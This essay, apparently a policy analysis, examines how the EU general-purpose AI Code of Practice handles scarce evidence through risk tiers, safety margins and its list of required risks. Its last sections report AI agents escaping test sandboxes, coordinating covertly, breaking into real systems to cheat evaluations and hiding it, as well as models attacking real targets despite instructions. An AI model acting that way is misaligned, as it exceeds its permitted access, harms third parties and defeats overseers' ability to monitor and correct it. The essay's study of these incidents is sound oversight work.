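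As of early December 2026, the panel is not publicly known to have issued a qualified alert. It may have sent one in confidence, since the rules don't clearly require it to publish alerts. But it had little reason to issue one about the autumn's incidents, because the AI Office already knew about them and was willing to put the panel's questions to the companies without an alert.

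## How does the Code of Practice handle risks with little data?

Most leading providers have agreed to assess their models as the Code of Practice prescribes, even though they have very little data on some of the harms. The Code's Safety and Security chapter names the precautionary principle only in recital (g), and that recital is fairly modest. The commitments on analysing and accepting risks are more demanding, although none mentions precaution.

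### What recital (g) adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes the precautionary principle as important, particularly for systemic risks where the scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". The Commission described precaution in similar terms in 2000.

When signatories identify systemic risks, they should project current trends forward, including how quickly people are adopting models and where research and development are heading. Suppose 1% of European households let an AI agent buy their electricity. Even if every copy of the model bought at the same moment, prices would barely move. But if that share doubles every six months, it will reach 16% in two years, and the provider should consider that larger share when deciding whether to include price swings in its list of risks.

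Every signatory already has to assess four harms, including cyberattacks and loss of control, so such projections matter mostly for other harms. They are weak evidence, but they are based on measurements, so a court would probably not dismiss a risk identified this way as purely hypothetical. However, the recital contains no criteria for judging projections, and two years of adoption figures can support very different conclusions about the next five years.

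Recital (g) also applies its method only to identifying risks. It doesn't make missing data a reason for a provider to add a safeguard or delay a release.

### Does the recital bind anyone?

The Commission can't fine a company for ignoring recital (g), because any fine would have to rest on a breach of the Act itself.

The recital can still influence how the Commission reads the commitments. Recital (i) requires signatories to interpret all of them in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) illustrates this kind of interpretation for a different commitment. The report starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and the purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have some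 practical effect.

Recital (g) is part of the text surrounding the commitments, so it matters most where a commitment is vague. Many of the measures require something "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a provider argued that a small safety margin was appropriate because nobody had any data on the risk, the AI Office could cite recital (g) against this. But the recital could not create a duty to stop a release if no commitment contained one.

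Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, never accepted the recital. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, it may affect them indirectly, because the Code informs how the Commission assesses other ways to comply.

### When a cheaper method is enough

Recital (a) probably has more practical effect than the better-known recital (g). Under recital (a), appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice.

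Suppose a provider wants to use a cheap multiple-choice test to check whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the model fails school-level chemistry even when skilled testers try to bring out its full ability, the test may be enough. If it does well on university chemistry, the test hasn't ruled out the risk, and the provider needs better methods, such as an experiment that compares people working with and without the model.

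So a provider can't use missing data as a reason to do less testing. Recital (a) puts the burden on the company that wants to save effort, and "conclusively" is a much higher standard than the EU courts apply to public authorities, which in *Pfizer* needed only enough scientific indications of a risk. But the word "often" leaves room for exceptions, and this is only a recital. The measures on evaluating models and on modelling and estimating risk turn its requirement into a commitment, and each requires at least state-of-the-art methods.

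State-of-the-art methods may still be poor. The Commission's Joint Research Centre described safety benchmarks for the Code's four main risks as still in development.

### Gathering evidence and estimating the risk

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk, and Measures 3.1 to 3.5 divide it into five tasks that can overlap.

1. The provider gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, for example from scientific papers, incident databases, interviews with experts and forecasts of general trends. Forecasting is only one of the suggested methods, so the Code doesn't strictly require the projections in recital (g).
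2. It evaluates the model. This must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which matters most when nobody has yet described the danger well enough to write a benchmark for it.
3. It models the risk by working out the steps through which the harm could occur.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
5. It monitors the model after release and gives independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

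The Code requires a provider to estimate a risk even when it lacks data, but the estimate can be very rough. The provider can rate the risk as "moderate", or rate its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". It can also give ranges, such as a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage. This flexibility is sensible because a precise probability for an AI-assisted pandemic would be mostly invented. But a rating like "moderate" is hard to prove wrong, and two companies may mean different things by it.

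The testing rules in Appendix 3 deal with uncertainty more directly. Testers must try at least as hard to get the model to perform at its best as the criminals in the relevant scenario would. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the three-day test discussed earlier would be hard to defend.

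Providers must also normally use independent external evaluators. A provider that searches early and still can't find qualified ones may proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which makes missing evidence a reason for caution.

The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, held its fourth meeting in July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests done before release. For a risk with little data, real-world use may provide the first good evidence, but only once the model is on the market.

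### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to set risk tiers, which are levels of risk that require stated safeguards once the model reaches them. The provider must define the tiers by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four the Code specifies.

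Tiers let a provider make decisions without knowing the probability of a disaster. Testers can measure whether an AI model breaks into a particular kind of computer network, even though nobody can say how often it will help to shut down a hospital. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds like these to decide what is acceptable, whereas established risk management uses the likelihood and severity of harm. The provider still has to assume some link between the test and the harm, and a precise test result won't help if that assumption is wrong.

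The provider must then add a safety margin when it compares the model with its criteria, much as an engineer rates a lift for less weight than its cable can hold. The margin must take account of uncertainty about:

- the sources of the risk, since a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, because testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong before;
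- the safeguards, which attackers may get around or switch off.

The safety margin is the clearest precautionary rule in the Code. The less a provider knows, the wider its margin should be, and better evidence can justify narrowing it. But the Code sets no formula or minimum for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must act if the risks "are not determined to be acceptable". This wording covers both a provider that has found an unacceptable risk and one that can't tell whether the risks are acceptable. In both cases, the provider must take the necessary steps before it goes ahead, including holding the model back, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks.

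This makes Measure 4.2 much stronger than recital (g), which only affects which risks a provider lists. On paper, the measure resembles the prior authorisation of a pesticide, except that the provider makes the decision itself. The provider must send the AI Office its reasons, including details of the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, but it doesn't need the Office's approval.

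A provider also has to act if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will "soon" stop being acceptable, though the Code doesn't define "soon". So a provider may have to restrict a model or add safeguards because of a forecast, even if the model passes every test today.

### Forecasts of the next tier

To apply that rule, a provider needs some idea of when its models will become more dangerous. Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to include forecasts of this in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. For every risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 50% chance by March 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of that year, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

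These forecasts are useful because some safeguards take a long time to build. A company can add a filter to its chatbot fairly quickly, but protecting a model's weights against skilled thieves may take many months.

The third Taskforce meeting, on 27 March 2026, dealt with these forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered several methods, including combining companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry. The Code already lets signatories use forecasts they have produced together.

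Combining companies' estimates could correct for one company's optimism, but the companies would need to forecast the same thing. Each sets its own risk tiers, so one company's "high" cyber risk may be another's "critical". Measure 1.1 also requires each company to estimate when it will reach its next tier, and an industry average can't show that. The leading company will probably get there earlier than average, so it shouldn't plan its safeguards around the average date.

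The Code has no penalty for a forecast that turns out to be wrong. This seems right, since a company that feared punishment would make its forecast ranges too wide to be useful. But someone should compare old forecasts with what happened, and the AI Office can do this because it receives the full frameworks and their updates.

### What limits precaution in the Code

#### Proportionality

Recital (c) requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the systemic risks, especially in how much detail a provider documents and reports. A provider also need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate.

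When data are scarce, a provider can't match its effort to the risk because it doesn't know how large the risk is. If it went by the number of recorded incidents, it would put the least effort into disasters that have never happened. It makes more sense to start from how bad the harm could be and reduce the effort only as evidence shows that the harm is unlikely or limited. Recitals (a) and (g) both support that reading.

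The Code also doesn't require a provider to compare the disadvantages of releasing a model with those of withholding it. In the fipronil ruling, the court expected a public authority to make that kind of comparison, but a company is normally free not to sell its product. The Code does take some account of the disadvantages of caution, since Recital (f) encourages safeguards that preserve useful abilities, for example in medicine.

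#### The provider decides what is acceptable

The provider sets its own tiers, margins and criteria and must justify them. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable probability of, say, a thousand deaths. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework for AI defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

In *Pfizer*, the Council, a political body, decided how much risk from antibiotic resistance society should tolerate. Under the Code, the company that profits from the model first decides how much risk everyone else has to bear. The AI Office can question that decision later, but it has no agreed figure to judge it against. I think this arrangement limits precaution more than any of the recitals do.

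#### Models similar to safe ones

For a given risk, a provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that would foreseeably make the risk materially worse. If the model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to use independent external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.

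This saves effort on models that add little danger, but the definition of a safe reference model is generous. Models that were on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment that newer models must complete, as long as the provider knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A provider could easily have no such grounds for a risk that nobody has studied much, so missing evidence counts in the model's favour, which is in tension with Measure 4.2.

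*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that comparing each model with a moving baseline could let the overall risk rise unnoticed. In principle this could happen under the Code, because a slightly more capable model can become the next reference model after its own full assessment. The Code slows this drift by requiring a wide enough safety margin in the comparison and by requiring every model to meet the provider's acceptance criteria. A provider can also change its tiers, but it must record how and why.

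### A model just under a tier

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research organisation METR, is a template for companies that want to follow the Code. One of its sample tiers for cyberattacks applies when a model succeeds half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR doesn't present the tier as a recommendation.

Suppose a provider gives its model 40 such challenges and the model solves 17, or 42.5%. That is below the tier, but 40 challenges is a small sample:

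standard error = √(0.425 × 0.575 / 40) ≈ 0.078

95% interval ≈ 42.5% ± 1.96 × 7.8 points ≈ 27% to 58%

The true success rate could therefore be well above 50%. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It doesn't show whether the challenges resemble real attacks, or whether hackers with better tools would get more out of the model than the company's testers did.

The Code requires the provider to test at least as hard as the relevant attackers would, normally to use external evaluators, and to apply a safety margin that reflects these uncertainties. The provider must then explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, not just report that 42.5 is less than 50. But the Code doesn't prescribe a 95% interval or any other statistical rule, so two companies could respond differently.

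One company might treat a tier as reached whenever the interval includes 50%, and apply that tier's safeguards before release. In METR's template, these include security strong enough to stop most thieves from stealing the weights, and identity checks for users who want the advanced hacking capabilities. The company may still be able to release the model if the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

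Another company might run more tests. If the model solved 85 of 200 challenges, the success rate would still be 42.5%, but the interval would narrow to about 36–49%. The company could then argue that the model is below the tier and release it with its existing safeguards. I think both responses would be lawful. But if outside testers had usually raised the scores of the second company's earlier models by ten points, the company would need a margin that also covered this increase, and 42.5% would no longer be low enough.

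A company that ran only the original 40 challenges would struggle to justify a margin of five points, because that is less than one standard error.

The second company also has to look ahead. If it expects an update in two months to raise the score to 55%, it needs to have the tier's safeguards ready by then, and Measure 4.2 may require it to act before the first release.

Companies have even more freedom over where to put the tier. A third company could set it at challenges that take an expert a full week, and the same model might fall far below it. The AI Office could object that the tier is too high to be appropriate, but it would have to argue about how much damage a model can do when it can complete challenges that take an expert eight hours, and the evidence on that is missing.

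### What companies' frameworks look like in practice

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the leading developers promised under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish safety frameworks, which the AI Act and Californian law increasingly require. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

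These frameworks use tiers or similar thresholds, as the Code requires, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that they typically lack explicit quantitative thresholds for the risk itself, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. They also tend to cover only some kinds of risk, according to the report. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists the three that the main companies track: cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research. Harmful manipulation is not on that list, although the Code requires measurable tiers for it.

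Some companies have put off defining thresholds where the evidence was thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that listed capabilities which could pose serious risks but for which the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic promised to keep assessing them and decide later. That described the uncertainty honestly, but for each of the Code's four main risks, a signatory must define at least one measurable tier that its model hasn't reached, even if it expects to revise that tier.

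Others say the Code leaves too much open. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises it for giving too little practical guidance on turning tiers and thresholds into a working risk management system. GovAI finds that companies' evaluations of biological risks are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a procedure for comparing thresholds across companies and applies it to expected harm from cyberattacks, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty in the calibration. A common method would make companies' choices easier to compare, but it wouldn't provide the missing data.

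Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these choices as decisions. This is overstated for signatories of the Code, who must justify their criteria and margins to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions that the Office can request. The criticism is fairer about public disclosure, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. An outside scientist who doubts a company's safety margin may therefore never find out how wide it was.

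## How were the harms that companies must assess chosen?

A provider sets risk tiers and safety margins only for the risks it has identified. The Code requires every signatory to assess four harms and leaves each to identify any others. The four exclude several harms for which there is more evidence, and some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested.

### Four harms for every signatory

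Commitment 2 covers the identification of risks, and Appendix 1 supplies the lists and criteria. Samwald and colleagues define four "specified systemic risks" there:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
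- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory must include all four harms, however little evidence it sees for them. A company whose engineers think loss of control is far-fetched must still develop scenarios for it and test the model. It can take their doubts into account only later, when it estimates how likely the harm is. The Code in effect treats these four harms as reasonably foreseeable.

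### The search for other harms

Measure 2.1 also requires an open search, which starts with the provider listing risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". These fall into the five types in the Act's definition, from risks to public health to risks to society as a whole. The provider must draw on examples in the Code, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent.

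When compiling the list, the provider must consider general research and forecasts, and what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information sent to it or published by the AI Office, the scientific panel, or other initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

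The panel can influence providers more easily by publishing a paper than by issuing a qualified alert. An alert requires a concrete risk from a particular model and the votes of a majority of members. A paper about AI models deceiving their makers would require neither, and signatories would still have to consider it.

The provider then analyses each risk on the list and decides which ones are systemic. Three characteristics are "essential". These are the three conditions in Article 3(65), including that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Six others only contribute: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, the harm can happen fast, it can set off further harms, it is hard to reverse, and a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage. The provider also examines where the risk could come from, using a list of 37 possible sources,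 including offensive hacking skills, discriminatory bias and the number of users.

None of the nine characteristics concerns how well the harm is documented. Suppose employers across Europe use a model to rank job applicants, and independent audits show that it marks down people with foreign-sounding names. The provider must consider discrimination because it is one of the Code's examples. Bias is also a listed source of risk, and the number of employers makes the impact large. But if a much older and weaker model is just as biased, the provider can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. The argument would be much weaker if employers trusted the new model with decisions they had never left to the old one. Even excellent audits might not settle this, because they measure how much the model discriminates, not whether its advanced capabilities make the discrimination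 worse.

If the provider keeps the risk, it has to write scenarios for it and analyse it like the other four. If it drops the risk, the Code's rules on testing, external evaluation and acceptance no longer apply to it.

### How the list changed in eight months

The independent experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final text.

| Harm | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
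|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Required, including disinformation | Required if large-scale and harmful | Required | Required |
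| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on in the open search |
| Privacy | Provider may add it | Provider must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on in the open search |
| Sexual images of children or made without consent | Open question | Provider must consider them | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on in the open search |

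Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed six risks before they had settled how to choose them. They asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic and which risks to add. Under one precautionary drafting principle, requirements should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and a provider might have to reduce such a risk or show robustly that the harm was extremely unlikely. The principle remained in the March draft.

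In December, the same group's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five by folding automated AI research into loss of human oversight. The drafters also published the criteria they had used. Some came from the Act's definition and some concerned the nature of the harm, such as its speed and irreversibility. Three were practical:

- Major international frameworks recognise the risk.
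- A model provider can assess it meaningfully, with methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop.
- Companies, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess some aspects of it.

These practical criteria are the closest the drafters came to asking for evidence. But the criteria concerned whether experts took a risk seriously and could measure it, not whether the harm had happened. They also favoured risks that companies had already chosen to study.

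The AI Office warned in a note to the December draft that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that didn't sign the code. It said the list might therefore fit better in official guidelines.

The main change came in March 2025, when the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the required risks to a list "for potential consideration". The drafters said they had "sharpened" the required list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the excluded risks serious, but thought that other legal rules dealt with them better, including the Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. They removed the practical criteria because these could change and depended on each company's circumstances.

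The March draft was inconsistent about how optional the other risks were. Its explanatory notes referred to risks that providers "may choose to assess". But the measure required a provider to select any other systemic risk that was specific to high-impact capabilities and that the provider could reasonably foresee the model "will pose". The measure therefore gave the provider no choice, but the duty applied only if the provider was fairly sure of the risk.

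The final text lowered that threshold. Providers now start from risks that "could" stem from the model, and they must draw on a list of examples that was previously only for potential consideration. The drafters added public mental health and concentration of power to the examples, and included capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the possible sources of risk. They did not restore discrimination to the required list.

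The final text is less strict about manipulation than the March draft. The draft's guidance came close to presuming the risk, because it treated the risk as existing unless the provider could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that its model would enable an AI system to use manipulative or deceptive techniques. The final definition does not include this test.

### Did better-documented harms lose out?

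The complaint about evidence began well before March. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the first draft neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Some in the industry agreed. Hugging Face warned in its comment on the draft, *EU AI Act*, that risks "more grounded in recent evidence" would probably get too few resources.

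After the third draft, CDT joined 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others in a letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025). They quoted the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which described several harms from general-purpose AI as "already well established", including scams, sexual images of children, biased outputs and privacy violations. They argued that the draft had replaced an investigation of risks with a selection by the provider, so external evaluators would look only at the risks the provider had selected.

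The letter also answered three arguments for the draft. The first was that the draft built on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The second was that harms to fundamental rights arise mainly in finished products. The signatories replied that these harms also depend on how a company trains its model, and that the Act makes model providers responsible regardless of anyone else's duties. The third was that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. The signatories called this a misreading of the Act.

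Eight people who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council made the same legal point more forcefully. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which was "never the intention" of the negotiators. They warned of the consequences if providers adopted more extreme political positions or facilitated foreign interference or election manipulation. They argued that capabilities help decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class, but that the provider of a model in that class must assess any systemic risk to health, safety, rights or society, regardless of severity. In their view, the Code's drafters had confused these two questions. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have played a part in weakening the Code.

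"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, given what the March draft's measure required. The legal argument also has a gap, because the letter's quotations from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) leave out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Those words make capabilities relevant to both questions.

### What the drafters could say in reply

When the final Code appeared, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter defended their reading in a statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They called this link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition, and wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". On that view, other laws should deal with harms that ordinary models can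 cause just as well, however serious.

The Code cites recital 110 as legal support for the four specified risks, along with the international approaches that the drafters must consider under Article 56. The recital does support them, since it mentions weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and threats to democratic processes. But the European Commission's text of the recital also mentions "discriminatory content", and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) rightly points out that it names harmful bias and privacy too. The recital therefore doesn't explain why discrimination isn't a fifth specified risk. To justify leaving it out, the drafters have to rely on the word "specific" in Article 3(65), which is defensible as long as the word requires only that advanced capabilities make a harm markedly worse.

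The argument that other laws already cover these harms is only partly right. Data protection law and the Act's rules on hiring software cover much discrimination, but they mostly bind the companies that build or use the finished product, which can't easily retrain the underlying model. The EU didn't specifically ban AI systems for making sexual images without consent until July 2026, more than a year after the drafters had moved that harm to the optional list.

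### The complaint that the list goes too far

Companies also objected that the Code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, complaining that it went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta was criticising the whole Code, but the same objection can be made to its list of risks.

This objection is weak against weapons, hacking and loss of control, which recital 110 describes in some detail. It is stronger against harmful manipulation, because the recital mentions disinformation and effects on democracy but not manipulation itself. It is strongest against some of the examples for the open search, such as "non-human welfare", which the recital does not mention. It is hard to see how animal suffering fits the Act's definition unless it also affects people or society.

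The drafters can reasonably answer, though, that the recital's list is expressly open and that Article 56 asks for a code that identifies the types and nature of systemic risks. A provider also only has to consider the examples. If animal welfare fails the essential criteria, the provider can drop it after a fairly short analysis.

### Evidence, severity or the model's contribution?

Severity mattered more than strength of evidence in choosing the harms, as the criteria on speed and irreversibility show. The court in *Pfizer* also gave weight to irreversibility. If strength of evidence had decided the list, discrimination and sexual abuse images would have been among the first entries. But severity alone can't have been enough, because major accidents and failures of critical infrastructure can kill many people, and the drafters left both among the examples instead of adding them to the list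 of harms that companies must assess.

The drafters justified shortening the list in March by pointing to the model's specific contribution to each risk, which is still an essential criterion in the final text. This criterion best explains why they dropped discrimination. Practicality probably mattered too, because the four remaining risks include those that the leading companies were already testing for.

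Researchers could study whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities by comparing older and newer models. The drafters cite no such comparison for discrimination in their explanation of the March changes. They seem to have relied on expert judgment, which is reasonable for a first list written in eight months but a weak basis for keeping that list unchanged. In their July statement, the chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

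Evidence can also bring a harm back into providers' assessments without a new version of the Code. If researchers showed that discrimination gets worse as models become more capable, or as employers let them make more important decisions, a provider would struggle to justify leaving it out. Another hundred documented cases of bias in ordinary models would add much less to the case for assessing it.

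## How much evidence is there for those harms?

When the drafters settled on the four specified risks in July 2025, they had little evidence beyond laboratory tests and expert opinion. By December 2026 there was much more evidence, but most of it concerned loss of control and cyberattacks.

Three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. Evidence of capability concerns what a model can do when given a task, such as breaking into a practice network. Evidence of behaviour concerns what models, or the people using them, do in practice. Evidence of harm concerns damage to real people or institutions. A model's ability to cause a harm is poor evidence of how often that harm occurs.

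### Loss of control

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This is close to the Code's definition. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, and the panel has no formal connection with the EU's scientific panel.

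Before 2026, the evidence came mainly from laboratories. Rudaw's coverage of an earlier report by the UN panel mentions controlled tests in which AI systems overrode their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Experts disagreed about what such results meant. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the International AI Safety Report of early 2025 found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

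#### The Hugging Face break-in

In mid-2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks without step-by-step direction, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, the agents got around the isolation and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

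The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that they inferred Hugging Face might hold relevant material, broke in, and took information that improved their scores.

There were about 1,200 agents, although early coverage often described only one. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

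OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on 5 July triggered a security response. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI later told the EU's AI Office about the incident.

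These missed warnings are better evidence of loss of control than the break-in. OpenAI could shut the model down once it understood the problem, but for weeks it did not know there was one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. If models conceal what they are doing, their owners may learn of a problem too late to prevent the damage.

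Hugging Face suffered a serious breach and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited, but points out that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

Outsiders have had only a brief look at the evidence. Three researchers carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jackson and Ford report that the researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) and more than a million message board entries. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. OpenAI also limited them to the period between 26 June and 13 July and gave them no access to the unreleased model. Both companies have confirmed the break-in, so the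 basic facts are fairly secure, but explanations of why the agents acted as they did are much less certain.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It found a fourth in August. In each case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

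In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it identified its surroundings as real. But when Anthropic re-ran that situation, the model usually continued its attack, so Anthropic suspects that the good outcome was luck.

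Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

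Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which is mildly reassuring. Dividing the seven bad runs by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because the scan was deliberately broad and included many transcripts in which the model had no way to reach an outside system. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one test, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

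The incidents at the two companies also differed. Each of Anthropic's runs involved a single copy of the model, and the company found no attempt to conceal anything or to pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. Large-scale coordination and attempts to hide misconduct appear only in the OpenAI case, and the outside investigation of that case was short.

#### A replay with more evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. During one of its hacking tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* counts 19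 separate attacks, 17 by Mythos 5 and the rest by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attacks caused no real-world harm.

AISI then tested whether the model would have behaved better with more information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, cut off the record of the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

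With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

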